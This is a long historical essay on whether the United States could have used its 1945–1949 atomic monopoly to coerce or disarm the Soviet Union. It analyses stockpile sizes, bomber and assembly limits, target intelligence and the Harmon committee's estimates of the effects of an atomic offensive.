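Political scientists still disagree about how much a nuclear advantage helps a government get its way. Matthew Kroenig makes the main argument that it does help, in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018). In his view, a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can run a greater risk of one, so its opponent is more likely to back down. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), he examined 20 crises between nuclear powers and found that the side with the larger arsenal won more often.

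*Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) argues that Kroenig and others confuse deterrence with compellence. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act, and compellence means forcing it to do something or to stop what it is already doing. Weapons that deter an opponent may be useless for compelling one. The paper reexamines four crises that supporters of superiority cite, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and concludes that the leaders involved found superiority irrelevant or, at worst, a source of dangerous pressure.

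All four of these crises, like Kroenig's 20, were between countries with nuclear weapons. During the American monopoly, the Soviet Union could not have answered an atomic attack in kind. If an atomic advantage ever gives a government the power to coerce, it should have done so then. The United States gained little from the monopoly, which is evidence against Kroenig's argument but doesn't refute it, since the United States hardly tried. Part of the case against superiority is also weaker for this period, because fear of nuclear retaliation could not have restrained Truman.

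Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) is more relevant to a monopoly because it includes threats against countries without nuclear weapons. It found that in more than 200 attempts at compellence, nuclear powers succeeded no more often than other countries. This could partly be because governments with nuclear weapons attempt harder cases, but the finding does not support Churchill's confidence that the Soviet Union would yield.

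The difference between deterrence and compellence matters even under a monopoly. The Soviet Union could refrain from attacking the Berlin airlift without admitting that it had given in. But ending the bomb program would have required Stalin to dismantle plants, let foreigners in and keep complying for years.

### What a credible ultimatum would have needed

If Truman had sent an ultimatum in January 1947, just after the United Nations commission voted for the American plan, he would first have had to decide what to demand. An order to stop making bombs would have been worthless if nobody could check compliance. Demanding the closure of particular plants would have been clearer, but the Americans did not know where most of them were. They would have had to demand general access to the Soviet Union, which Stalin had the strongest reasons to refuse.

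Stalin seems more likely to have met an ultimatum with partial compliance than with either the surrender Churchill expected or an open refusal. In November 1946 he had let Molotov accept permanent inspection in principle while keeping the veto. He could have admitted some inspectors, shown them a few laboratories and argued about the rest. Truman would then have had to decide whether to start a war because inspectors could not visit a district in the Urals. Iraq did much the same after 1991. It accepted inspection as a condition of the ceasefire and then obstructed the inspectors for years, while the countries that had defeated it disagreed about how to respond.

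The deadline would also have been hard to set. Inspectors would have needed months to search such a large country, and the Soviet Union could have used those months to hide equipment and prepare its army. Once the production reactor started in June 1948, the Soviet Union would soon have had plutonium, and a few kilograms of it are far easier to hide than a reactor. A deadline would therefore have been most useful before the middle of 1948, but few American officials saw a reason to hurry then.

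The threat also needed visible forces. The American armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947, which gave Stalin evidence that the country had little desire for another war. The government kept the number of its bombs secret, which concealed how few it had but also made it harder to convince Stalin that an attack would be devastating. Moving aircraft to forward bases would have been a clearer signal, provided the aircraft could carry atomic bombs.

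Most of those bases were on other countries' territory. The United States needed British airfields to reach many Soviet cities, and until a new agreement in January 1948, it also needed British consent to use the bomb. Churchill wanted an ultimatum, but Clement Attlee's Labour government was in power. France and the other countries of Western Europe would have had even more to lose, since the Soviet army could have reached them within weeks. In his letter to Marseille, Russell was willing to accept the destruction of Western Europe to win the war. An American president would have had to persuade Western European governments to accept it too, or threaten war while Stalin could see that they opposed it.

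## How many bombs the United States could have delivered

An ultimatum or a war would have depended on how many atomic bombs American aircraft could explode over Soviet targets. In September 1945, the Army Air Forces first worked out how many bombs they wanted. Major General Lauris Norstad, one of their senior planners, sent the estimate to Groves on September 15, less than two weeks after Japan's formal surrender. The estimate and Groves's reply are both in the National Archives' *Stockpile, Storage, and Military Characteristics* (1980).

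### The requirement of September 1945

The planners wanted to cripple the Soviet Union's ability to fight at the start of a war, so they counted only the bombs that had to be ready on the first day and made no allowance for a long war. Their target list had 66 cities, which made 95 percent of Soviet aircraft and 97 percent of Soviet tanks. Fifteen had first priority because they contained most of the major industries.

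The planners thought three well-placed bombs would throw a modern city of any size into chaos. They assigned three bombs each to ten of the priority cities, two each to four others and one to the last, for a total of 39. For all 66 cities, they set the number of bombs by the city's size, with six for the largest, for a total of 204. They added 20 bombs to each total, ten for air bases an enemy might set up in the Western Hemisphere and ten for isolating a battlefield, for example by closing the Suez Canal.

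Some bombs would never reach their targets. The planners noted that American bombers attacking Germany early in the air offensive had lost at most 28 percent of their number on a single mission. They expected longer flights and fiercer opposition over the Soviet Union, so they assumed a loss of 35 percent. From B-29 records, they expected 75 percent of the bombs to fall within 3,500 feet of the target, half the radius of destruction at Hiroshima. These two figures gave the effective delivery rate, the share of bombs sent out that would explode close enough to the target:

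0.65 × 0.75 = 0.4875, or about 48 percent

Minimum: (39 + 20) ÷ 0.48 = 123 bombs

Optimum: (204 + 20) ÷ 0.48 = 466 bombs

The planners assumed that every lost bomber would be shot down before it dropped its bomb. Some would have been lost on the way home, so this assumption was slightly pessimistic.

Groves replied on September 26 that the number was "excessive". The planners had assumed each bomb would destroy about four square miles, and he thought they should at least double that area. He also saw no need to flatten a city completely. Photographs of Hiroshima showed most of its concrete buildings still standing, but Groves pointed out that the bomb had blown out the windows and gutted the interiors.

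He did not suggest another total. If one bomb is enough for each city, the same method gives:

Minimum: (15 + 20) ÷ 0.48 = 73 bombs

Optimum: (66 + 20) ÷ 0.48 = 179 bombs

One bomb might well have been enough for Molotov (now Perm), which covered less than six square miles. But Moscow covered 110, and even if a bomb had destroyed twice the area, that would have been only about 7 percent of the city. Norris (2013) contends in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* that American goals for nuclear forces were always arbitrary. The first goal partly supports his claim, since the same method can justify anything from 73 to 466 bombs.

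### When the stockpile reached the requirement

The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the official stockpile totals. The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, gives higher totals.

| Year | Official total | NRDC total |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
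| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |
| 1951 | 438 | 640 |
| 1952 | 841 | 1,005 |

The two series almost certainly describe the same stockpile at different times of year. Every NRDC total is the midpoint between the official totals for that year and the next, rounded up where necessary, so 110 is halfway between 50 and 170. This makes sense if the official totals are for June 30, when the government's fiscal year ended, and NRDC was estimating the totals for December 31.

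Other evidence suggests that the official totals are June counts. Air Force Magazine's *Atomic Boom and Bust* (2010) plots them by fiscal year. *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, a history of the early hydrogen bomb program, cites the historian David Rosenberg's counts of nine plutonium cores in mid-1946 and 13 a year later, which match the official totals. Battle's *Atomic Cowboys* (2026) gives 292 bombs for June 1950, close to the official 299. The 1945 total is an exception, because the United States had not yet tested a bomb that June. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* uses the higher series, so both are still in use.

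Counts also differ because "stockpile" could mean several things. A bomb consisted of a core of fissile material and a much larger assembly of explosives and electrical parts. In mid-1947 the United States had 13 cores but 29 assemblies. According to the writer Richard Rhodes, it had 50 cores by the end of that year and enough other parts for more than 100 bombs. The count of nine cores for mid-1946 may also include the two that the Navy and Army detonated at Bikini that July.

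The table below gives the estimated date when the stockpile reached each requirement, assuming steady growth between official totals. The last column shows how the dates change if those totals are year-end figures.

| Requirement | Bombs | Reached, if totals are for June 30 | Reached, if totals are for December 31 |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 15 cities, one bomb each | 73 | September 1948 | March 1949 |
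| 15 cities, as the Army Air Forces planned | 123 | February 1949 | August 1949 |
| 66 cities, one bomb each | 179 | July 1949 | January 1950 |
| 66 cities, as the Army Air Forces planned | 466 | July 1951 | January 1952 |

The United States therefore had the minimum number of bombs for at most the last seven months before the Soviet test, and perhaps for only a few weeks. It reached the optimum number about two years after the monopoly ended.

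Hardly anyone knew how few bombs there were. In February 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers closed their notebooks while a commissioner, Robert Bacher, recited the numbers. *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), adds that a document prepared for Truman that spring had blank spaces for the quantities. When Truman heard the true position in April, one person present thought he "looked grim and gray". Military planners knew even less. Battle reports that Broiler, an Air Force war plan of 1947, assumed at least 100 bombs would be available, about twice as many as the country had in June 1948.

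### Turning parts into usable bombs

The stockpile consisted of parts because the Nagasaki-type bomb could not stay assembled for long. According to the military historian James Abrahamson, its batteries took a day to charge and needed recharging after three more days, and the crew had to remove the bomb's outer casing to reach them. He adds that the plutonium core gave off enough heat to soften the explosives around it within hours, so the assembly team had to insert it shortly before takeoff.

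The initiator, a walnut-sized ball of polonium and beryllium at the center of the core, released neutrons when the surrounding explosives crushed it. Half of the remaining polonium decayed about every four months, so the United States needed a steady supply of new initiators just to keep its existing bombs working. In early 1947 it was still making them in temporary wartime facilities that could produce only a few.

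The civilian scientists who had assembled the wartime bombs were also leaving. When the new commissioners visited Los Alamos in January 1947, their chairman, Lilienthal, came away believing that the laboratory had only one or two working bombs, and he called it one of the saddest days of his life.

Groves had already begun to train soldiers to replace the scientists. In August 1946 the Army activated an assembly unit at Sandia Base in New Mexico, with about 60 young engineering officers, none of whom had studied atomic energy. They divided the work among nuclear, electrical and mechanical teams and cut the assembly time from days to hours. By the end of the year they had assembled a complete bomb and loaded it onto a B-29.

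The bomb assembly team held its first full rehearsal away from home, Operation Ajax, in November 1947. To imitate a move overseas, the team took the parts of six bombs, without live cores, on a long roundabout flight to an airfield in Utah. They assembled the bombs in a portable building and handed them to bomber crews, who flew practice missions and dropped one bomb in California, where its explosives went off at the right height. The exercise also showed that many of the stored parts needed lengthy repairs before use.

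At about this time, according to *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, assembling 20 bombs would have taken about a month. By January 1949 the Army had seven qualified teams. The Ajax team had prepared six bombs in an 11-day exercise, so seven such teams might have prepared about 40 in the same time. Assembly probably stopped being the tightest limit only in the last months of the monopoly.

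### Aircraft, crews and bases

Until 1948 only specially modified B-29s could carry an atomic bomb. Each had a frame and hook in its bomb bay to hold a weapon of about five tons, and wiring to monitor the bomb in flight. The Army Air Forces had 46 of these aircraft at the end of the war, but only 23 still worked at the end of 1946. Around the beginning of 1948 there were 35, with 20 crews trained to use the bomb.

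On the planners' own assumptions, this force could have hit its targets with about 16 bombs in two months. If all 20 crews had taken off with a bomb each, then at the 1945 rates about ten bombs would have exploded close enough to their targets and seven crews would have been lost. The other 13 crews could then have carried 13 more bombs, of which about six would have been effective. Assembling and dropping all these bombs would have taken the two months. The planners wanted to use 39 bombs on the 15 priority cities at once, though by Groves's looser standard 16 might have been just enough. Sending ordinary bombers along as decoys could have reduced the losses, and new crews could have trained in the meantime.

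These aircraft could not reach the Soviet Union from the continental United States and return. Planners in 1945 put the B-29's radius at 2,000 miles and concluded that the country had to keep bases in Europe and Asia until the longer-range B-36 was ready. The Air Force received its first B-36 in 1948 but did not fully deploy the aircraft until 1951. Air Force leaders privately accepted that B-29 crews would have to fly one-way missions to reach some of the targets in Broiler.

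Britain was the obvious base. In July 1946 General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the Army Air Forces, and Sir Arthur Tedder, the head of the Royal Air Force, informally agreed to prepare several British airfields for atomic operations. According to Abrahamson, they did not consult the president or the prime minister. Groves sent officers to supervise the construction of places to assemble and load the bombs. The work was nearly finished in October when an American newspaper column falsely claimed that the bombs were already in Britain. Tedder suspended construction, fearing that the public would find out about the work.

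Construction of the assembly buildings resumed only in October 1948, during the Berlin blockade, and finished before the end of the year. Even if the B-29s that the United States sent to Britain that July had been able to carry atomic bombs, the buildings would not have been ready. American planners also judged the few 6,000-foot runways in Britain "inadequate for the B-29", and the region around Cairo and the Suez Canal had only one runway of suitable length.

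The bomber force was in poor condition. In 1947 the Air Force considered only two of its 55 groups operationally effective. In October 1948 its leaders made General Curtis LeMay the new head of the Strategic Air Command, which operated the atomic bombers. LeMay dismissed the command's senior officers and brought in men who had served with him in the Pacific. Even so, only 44 percent of the command's aircraft were ready for combat in 1949.

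### Finding the targets

Crews also needed to know where to drop their bombs. The intelligence officers who compiled the 1945 target list warned that there had been no Soviet census since 1939 and that industry had moved during the war. They could not tell how many people had returned to the cities the Germans had occupied. For some cities, they guessed the area and marked the number "estimate based upon no data". One was Magnitogorsk, a steelmaking city among the 15 priority targets.

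By 1947 the Air Force had a catalog of more than 5,000 possible targets, including 4,000 industrial ones in the Soviet Union. But the catalog was much more useful for identifying factories than for helping crews find them. Crews' folders contained old and often inaccurate information, and the United States had few recent aerial photographs of the Soviet interior. To fill the gaps, intelligence officers interviewed former soldiers in Germany, Austria and Japan who had fought against the Soviet Union. Much of what they learned was also incomplete or out of date.

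Cities were easier to find than individual plants. In May 1949 an Air Force-led committee under General Hubert Harmon judged that existing intelligence was good enough to attack the 30 most important of the 70 cities in the current war plan. It expected to gather the intelligence for the other 40 during the first two weeks of a war. That schedule was reasonable for a long bombing campaign but would have ruled out a single surprise attack on all 70.

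### The first evaluation of bomber losses

Nobody outside the Air Force thoroughly tested the assumption that most of the bombers would get through until after the monopoly ended. In October 1948 the Navy's top officer, Admiral Louis Denfeld, expressed "honest and sincere misgivings" about sending bombers deep into the Soviet Union without fighter escorts. The Navy was competing with the Air Force for money, so Denfeld had an interest in raising these doubts, but James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, shared some of them. That December the government set up the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group to examine the question independently.

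The group studied Offtackle, a war plan that called for dropping 220 atomic bombs on 104 cities in its first stage. According to Battle, the group concluded in February 1950 that the Strategic Air Command could support only a third of the planned flights, and only if it had first claim on transport aircraft. The group expected Soviet defenses to destroy half the bombers in a daylight attack and a third at night.

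The estimate for night attacks was very close to the 35 percent that Norstad's planners had assumed in 1945. Losing half the bombers would have reduced the effective delivery rate to 37.5 percent, again assuming 75 percent accuracy and that every lost bomber went down before dropping its bomb. The minimum requirement would then have risen from 123 bombs to about 157, and the optimum from 466 to about 597.

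An attack in 1947 would probably have met weaker resistance than a later one. The MiG-15, the jet fighter that proved effective against B-29s in the Korean War, entered service only around the end of the monopoly. The American stockpile was growing quickly by then, but Soviet air defenses were growing quickly too.

### Whether a decision in 1945 could have produced more bombs sooner

The United States had so few bombs partly because nobody had decided to build many. Norstad's planners noted that there was no approved program for producing them. In October 1945 a board led by Spaatz found no reason for "a material change" in the size or organization of the postwar Air Force. The Manhattan Project had told its members little about the bomb, and they expected it to remain scarce and expensive. *Building a Strategic Air Force* (Moody 1995), the Air Force's official history, dates the decision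 to build a strong atomic striking force to the end of 1947.

Making that decision two years earlier would have been a fairly small change to history, since the Army Air Forces had already put their requirement in writing. But an order from Truman would not have been enough to produce 123 bombs. The first obstacle was the condition of the three reactors at Hanford. Running them hard in 1945 had made their graphite swell, which bent the tubes that held the uranium. Had the swelling continued, all three might have become unusable within a few years. In early 1946 the Army shut down the oldest reactor to keep it in reserve and ran the other two at reduced power. By 1947 Hanford was making only a fraction of the plutonium it had made during the war.

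At their design power, the three reactors together could have made enough plutonium for a bomb every eight days, or about 45 a year. If they had run at that power without stopping from October 1945, they would have supplied 123 bombs by the middle of 1948, only about eight months before the stockpile actually reached that number. Running them this way would have put the reactors at risk. They also made the polonium for the initiators, so if all three had failed, the existing bombs would have stopped working too.

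New reactors would have reduced the risk. The Manhattan Project built its first Hanford reactor in about a year, and a reactor begun in late 1945 could have added about 15 bombs a year from 1947. It would have needed uranium. Hewlett and Duncan report that ore was scarce in early 1947, yet the Hanford plants were discarding the uranium left over after they extracted the plutonium. Chemists had an idea for a process that would recover this uranium too, but the Army had been reluctant to pay for research that would be useful only after the war.

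Better bomb designs would have helped more, because they needed less fissile material per bomb. In April and May 1948, Los Alamos tested three new designs in the Pacific in Operation Sandstone. One improvement increased the explosive power by about 75 percent for the same amount of material. Los Alamos Science (1983), the laboratory's magazine, explains that the tests opened the way to mass production and confirmed that uranium-235 could be used in implosion bombs, which crush a core inward. This mattered because the Oak Ridge plants were running well, but the only wartime weapon to use their uranium was the very inefficient gun design dropped on Hiroshima. Some implosion cores in the stockpile already contained uranium-235 by the end of 1947. The stockpile grew by 120 bombs in the year after June 1948, compared with 37 the year before.

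These designs could have come sooner. Los Alamos scientists had done some of the preparatory work before the war ended, but most of the leading ones left soon afterward. In 1946 the laboratory's theorists completed only one of the large punched-card calculations they used to design implosion bombs, and in 1947 only two. Robert Osborne, a former weapon designer, said that a staff shortage had delayed Sandstone from 1947 to 1948. If the laboratory had kept more of its wartime scientists by offering better pay and housing, the tests might have taken place in early 1947.

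If the government had done all this, the three reactors would have run at full power from October 1945 and supplied about 68 bombs by April 1947. New designs would then have doubled the rate to about 90 a year, which is still less than the actual increase after Sandstone. The stockpile would have reached 123 in November 1947. Breakdowns and ore shortages would probably have delayed this into 1948, but the stockpile could still have reached that size nearly a year earlier than it did. It is less plausible that the whole growth of the stockpile could have happened two years earlier, because the rapid increase after Sandstone drew partly on uranium-235 that Oak Ridge had been accumulating since the war.

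The United States would have had to prepare bombers and assembly teams as fast as it made bombs. This would have been easier than making plutonium, because the country had thousands of B-29s it could modify, and the first assembly unit was ready for a full rehearsal 15 months after the Army activated it. British airfields could have been ready in 1946 if Tedder had not stopped the work. With an early enough start, the United States might have had the minimum force a few months before the Soviet production reactor started in June 1948.

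It is harder to explain why Truman would have given the order. In 1945 Groves thought the Soviet Union needed 20 years to build a bomb, soldiers and scientists wanted to go home, and the government was preparing to offer international control. Groves put off long-range plans for the bomb program until January 1946 because he was waiting for Congress to pass a law on atomic energy. The United States never had an accurate forecast of the Soviet test, which would have been the strongest reason to hurry.

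## What an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would have achieved

More bombs would have preserved the monopoly only if dropping them could have stopped the Soviet program. The United States could have attacked only the atomic plants and hoped that Stalin would not respond by going to war, or it could have bombed the cities and industries that supported the Soviet war effort. American planners studied the larger attack in detail and expected it to kill millions of people but still leave the Soviet army able to overrun much of Western Europe.

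### A strike on the atomic plants alone

The smaller attack looked efficient because the Soviet Union had only one plutonium production reactor during the monopoly, and destroying it would have cut off the supply of fissile material. In 1950 Major General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, said he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week" if ordered to (Time, *Background For War*, 1950), and the Air Force suspended him.

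To do this, the Air Force would have had to know where the plants were. Most of the dates below come from Lowenhaupt.

| Site | What it did | When Western intelligence located it |
|---|---|---|
| Sukhumi area, on the Black Sea | German scientists studied ways to separate uranium | February 1946 |
| Elektrostal, 60 km east of Moscow | Made uranium metal | Between October 1946 and July 1947 |
| Near Kyshtym, in the southern Urals | Made the plutonium for the first bomb | No confirmed location by May 1949; British analysts traced a German research group to the area in 1951 |
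| Laboratory No. 2, in Moscow | Kurchatov's laboratory | About 1952 |
| Verkh Neyvinsk, in the Urals | Made the uranium-235 for a test in 1951 | 1955 |

The uranium metal factory at Elektrostal was the best target the United States could have found in time. In 1947 the Soviet production reactor still lacked its uranium. Bombing the factory would have delayed the supply, though a metal factory is easier to replace than a reactor.

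The sites in the Urals were much harder to find. The Soviet government built its atomic cities in dense forest deep inside the country, partly to help them survive an atomic attack, and left them off maps. According to Dagger and Cloak's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945-70* (2007), secrecy was the main reason it moved the plutonium complex from the site first proposed. British analysts found the German group near Kyshtym by comparing the weather described in its censored letters with Soviet weather charts, then matching one man's account of his journey to railway timetables. American U-2 spy planes first photographed Soviet nuclear sites in August 1957 (Lowenhaupt describes choosing the targets in *Mission to Birch Woods*).

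General Harmon's committee reported on the current war plan in May 1949. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) noted that planners had reserved some bombs for Soviet atomic plants but still did not know enough to assign any of those bombs to a target.

Suppose that the Air Force had known where all five of Anderson's "nests" were. Harmon and colleagues assumed that half the bombs would fall within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. With a normal scatter, about 61 percent would then fall within 3,500 feet, the distance that planners had used in 1945. If 65 percent of the bombers got through, as those planners had also assumed, the chances would have been:

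One bomb on one site: 0.65 × 0.61 = about 40 percent

At least one hit from five bombs on one site: 1 − 0.60⁵ = about 92 percent

At least one hit on each of five sites: 0.92⁵ = about 66 percent

The strike would have used 25 bombs, half the stockpile of June 1948, and would have had a two-in-three chance of hitting every site. That estimate is generous, because a bomb 3,500 feet away might not have wrecked a reactor behind thick concrete. Kyshtym is also more than 2,200 miles from both London and Cairo, so B-29 crews could not have flown there and back.

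### How long rebuilding would have taken

A successful strike would have delayed the Soviet bomb by roughly the time needed to replace what was destroyed. The Soviet Union had built the production reactor in about 18 months, with some 70,000 forced laborers, and tested a bomb 14 months after the reactor started. If American bombs had destroyed the reactor as it started in June 1948, and the Soviet Union had begun another at once, the first test would have come in early 1951, about 18 months late. An attack in the summer of 1949 would have had to find and destroy the finished plutonium as well.

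The second reactor might have been built faster, because the engineers had already solved the main problems and uranium was no longer scarce. At the rate that American intelligence estimated in July 1949, the Soviet Union was getting enough uranium for a new reactor every three or four months. But the bombing might have killed many of the people who knew how to build one, and the government might have insisted on a safer site. In 1950 it began building a plutonium complex inside a mountain near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, and the first reactor there did not start until 1958.

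The American Weapons Systems Evaluation Group was no more optimistic in the mid-1950s. Its briefing WSEG 12 estimated that 25 weapons, 15 of them hydrogen bombs, would almost completely stop Soviet production of atomic weapons for the first year of a war. This assumed that intelligence had not missed a large part of the industry.

A well-informed strike in 1948 might therefore have delayed the Soviet bomb by one to three years, about as much as stricter denial during the war could have. To delay it further, the United States would have had to find the new plants and bomb them too.

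### Why a limited strike would probably have led to general war

American planners assumed that any war with the Soviet Union would be total. George Lincoln, the head of the Joint Chiefs' strategic planning group, called another war "the equivalent of an Armageddon" (quoted in Gentile, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, 2000).

Kurchatov's laboratory was in Moscow and the uranium factory was nearby, so a thorough attack on the atomic program would have meant dropping an atomic bomb on the Soviet capital. Stalin could not have known that the Americans intended to stop there. He had no atomic bombs, but he could have retaliated with his army, which was within a few hundred miles of the Rhine.

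Stalin might still have held back. He had avoided shooting at the Berlin airlift, and invading Western Europe would have exposed his other cities to the remaining American bombs. But if an American president thought general war even fairly likely and was prepared to risk it, he had good military reasons to start with the full offensive instead of a limited strike. The planners expected Soviet air defenses to be least effective against the first attacks. A strike on five plants would have given up the advantage of surprise and allowed Stalin time to disperse his aircraft and fuel.

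### How the Harmon committee measured the full offensive

Harmon's committee had two members each from the Army, Navy and Air Force. Forrestal had asked for the study in October 1948, the same month that Denfeld questioned whether the bombers would reach their targets. The committee evaluated Trojan, a war plan for atomic attacks on 70 urban areas within about 30 days. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012), the plan required 133 bombs, including eight for Moscow and seven for Leningrad.

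The committee's instructions excluded whether the bombers would reach their targets, so Harmon and colleagues assumed that all the bombs would be delivered, although some would miss their aiming points. On that assumption, they expected the offensive to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. Of the 28 million people in the target cities, they expected up to 2.7 million to be killed and another 4 million to be hurt.

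The casualty figures come from a simple calculation. At Hiroshima the bomb killed about 15,000 people for each square mile it destroyed, in a city with 35,000 people per square mile. The Soviet target cities had about 10,000 per square mile, which reduces the deaths to about 4,300 for each square mile. The committee expected damage over 650 square miles, or nearly five for each bomb, which gives about 21,000 deaths. It used a round figure of 20,000, with another 30,000 injured:

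133 × 20,000 = 2.66 million deaths

133 × 30,000 = 3.99 million other casualties

The committee thought these totals might be an upper limit, because both Japanese cities had been hit at busy times of day.

The estimate for industry depended more on judgment. The 650 square miles were about a quarter of the area of all Soviet cities with more than 50,000 people, where nearly all Soviet industry was thought to be. The committee therefore estimated that bombs would put 20 to 30 percent of industry out of use until major rebuilding was done. The final figure of 30 to 40 percent also allowed for dead and injured workers, and for undamaged factories that could not get supplies.

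The committee also calculated what would happen if fewer bombs arrived.

| Share of bombs delivered | Urban area damaged (square miles) | Share of Soviet urban area | Deaths | Other casualties |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 165 | 7% | 750,000 | 1 million |
| 50% | 325 | 13% | 1.5 million | 2 million |
| 75% | 490 | 20% | 2.25 million | 3 million |
| 100% | 650 | 26% | 3 million | 4 million |

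The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group later predicted that the attackers would lose a third of their bombers if they flew at night and half if they flew by day. With those losses, the offensive would have damaged about 17 percent of the urban area in night raids or 13 percent in day raids. If the committee's final estimate is reduced in proportion, the Soviet Union would have lost 20 to 27 percent of its industrial capacity to night raids or 15 to 20 percent to day raids.

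The committee did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender even if every bomb arrived. It thought bombing would convince most people that Soviet propaganda about foreign enemies was true and increase their will to fight. A minority might hope to be freed from the government, but the Allies could use that hope only if their forces followed up promptly. The war with Germany supported the committee's view, since the Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people, ten times as many as the offensive would kill, and had not given up. But the offensive would have killed its victims within a month, and nobody knew how a government would hold up under such rapid losses.

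The Joint Chiefs of Staff generally accepted the conclusions but added reservations in a draft memorandum to the secretary of defense, which they revised on July 28, 1949. They thought the overall figure for industry understated the damage to the most important targets, and that the speed of the attack would slow recovery. They said no one could firmly estimate the psychological effects. The committee had warned that atomic bombing would lead enemies to use any weapons of mass destruction they had, but the chiefs replied that the Soviet Union would do so anyway. They planned to reconsider the conclusions once they had an estimate of how many bombs would reach their targets.

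The committee itself favored using the bomb, and called the early use of atomic weapons an advantage of the highest importance because no other weapon could do so much damage so quickly. But its findings undercut the expectation that bombing alone would win the war.

### Why oil was the weakest point

Because the bombs would not damage all industries equally, the committee also examined several of them separately.

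| Industry | Capacity severely damaged | Expected effect |
|---|---:|---|
| High-grade aviation gasoline | 70–95% | A critical shortage for the air force |
| Aircraft engines | 65–80% | A gradual loss of air power |
| Oil refining | 60–75% | Less movement by the army once stocks ran down |
| Synthetic rubber | 50–60% | Critical shortages from the second year |
| Aircraft assembly | 45–55% | A gradual loss of air power |
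| Raw steel | 35–50% | Shortages of weapons later in the war |
| Machine tools | 25–30% | Severe but not critical |
| Electric power | Negligible | Local failures |

Refineries were a good target because there were few of them, the armed forces could not do without their products, and the industry was already working at full capacity. The Soviet Union was good at repairing railways and bridges, but the committee expected it to struggle to repair more complicated plants. The committee recommended considering oil refining as the main objective of the whole offensive.

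Oil shortages would have taken time to affect the fighting. The committee described Soviet fuel stocks as short but sufficient for the first operations, and could not say when they would run out. American intelligence also expected the Soviet Union to seize the Middle Eastern oil fields early in the war, although the Soviets would then have had to repair whatever the Allies destroyed before leaving.

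The Soviet Union had survived the other kinds of losses before. In 1941 Germany overran the region that had made more than half of Soviet steel. The Soviet Union moved factories east and kept fighting, with help from the United States and Britain, including a large part of its high-grade aviation fuel. It would have had no such help in a war against them.

### The race between the bombers and the Soviet army

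The Soviet army would have advanced using supplies it already had. The table compares Trojan's schedule with the Soviet timetable that British and American intelligence expected.

| Days after the war begins | Soviet army | American bombers |
|---|---|---|
| 5–10 | Reaches the Rhine | Drop the first 25 bombs on day 9 |
| 14 | In Belgium and northern France | Finish attacking the first 30 cities |
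| 25–30 | Reaches the Seine | Finish attacking the other 40 cities, using most of the stockpile |
| 50–60 | Reaches the Pyrenees and the Atlantic | Continue with new atomic bombs and conventional ones |
| 60–80 | Holds most of the Middle East's oil region | |

The officers who drew up the Soviet timetable had left out the effects of atomic bombing because nobody had told them how large the attack would be. The Harmon committee concluded that the attack would not "seriously" impair the first Soviet advance into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, but that shortages of fuel and equipment would increasingly weaken the Soviet forces after that.

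Both schedules assumed that the Soviet Union would start the war. In a preventive war the United States would have chosen the date, so it could have moved its bombers forward beforehand and attacked on the first day. The Soviet army would have been less prepared and might have taken weeks longer to reach the Atlantic. But its tanks, ammunition and fuel would still have been in central Europe, and nearly all the American bombs would have fallen on cities far behind the army.

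### Losing and retaking Western Europe in the war plans

In every war plan from 1946 until the end of the monopoly, American planners expected to lose most of continental Europe. Pincher, drafted in the spring of 1946, listed 113 Soviet divisions and 84 from Soviet satellites against 17 Western ones. The planners hoped that the Allies could hold on in Italy or Spain. They also planned to mobilize for an invasion of the Soviet Union in case the air offensive was not enough.

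Under Halfmoon, a 1948 war plan, Western troops would retreat to the Rhine, resist there as best they could, and then evacuate through French and Italian ports, much as the British had from Dunkirk in 1940. American bombers would begin the counterattack about 15 days into the war, and a land invasion would retake the continent at an unspecified later date. The aim of Bushwacker, a longer-range plan from the same year, was to push the Soviet Union back to its 1939 borders.

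Gentile finds that by 1948 planners were moving from planning only to withdraw to planning a fighting retreat and an attempt to hold the Rhine. He attributes the change to the need to keep European governments united against the Soviet Union. But the forces needed to defend the Rhine did not yet exist. The war plan Offtackle, from late 1949, kept the Rhine as the preferred line and provided for an early return to the continent if the Allies could not hold that line.

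Under the plans, Western Europeans would have gone through a Soviet occupation and then a second liberation. American bombers would also have had to attack any railways, ports and refineries in Western Europe that the Soviet army was using, as they had during the German occupation.

### How strong the Soviet army really was

The planners may have exaggerated the Soviet army's strength. The Soviet armed forces shrank from about 11 million people in 1945 to fewer than 3 million in 1948. As early as June 1946, *Soviet military power* (Eliot, 1946) argued that Americans overestimated Soviet strength and that Soviet leaders encouraged this because it helped them in negotiations.

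The political scientist Matthew Evangelista made the best-known case for this view in *Stalin's Postwar Army Reappraised* (1982). Western governments usually said the Soviet Union had 175 divisions, but he pointed out that only about a third were at full strength and that another third had few troops. Much of the army still relied on horses for transport, and many of the troops in Eastern Europe were busy with occupation duties. Evangelista concluded that the Soviet Union could not have carried out the rapid invasion that Western governments feared.

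Ojserkis disagrees in *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race*. He accepts that the Truman administration may have overstated Soviet strength but argues that the Soviet Union was still clearly superior in conventional forces. American occupation troops in Germany had no armor or air support and spent most of their time keeping order and removing Nazis from public life.

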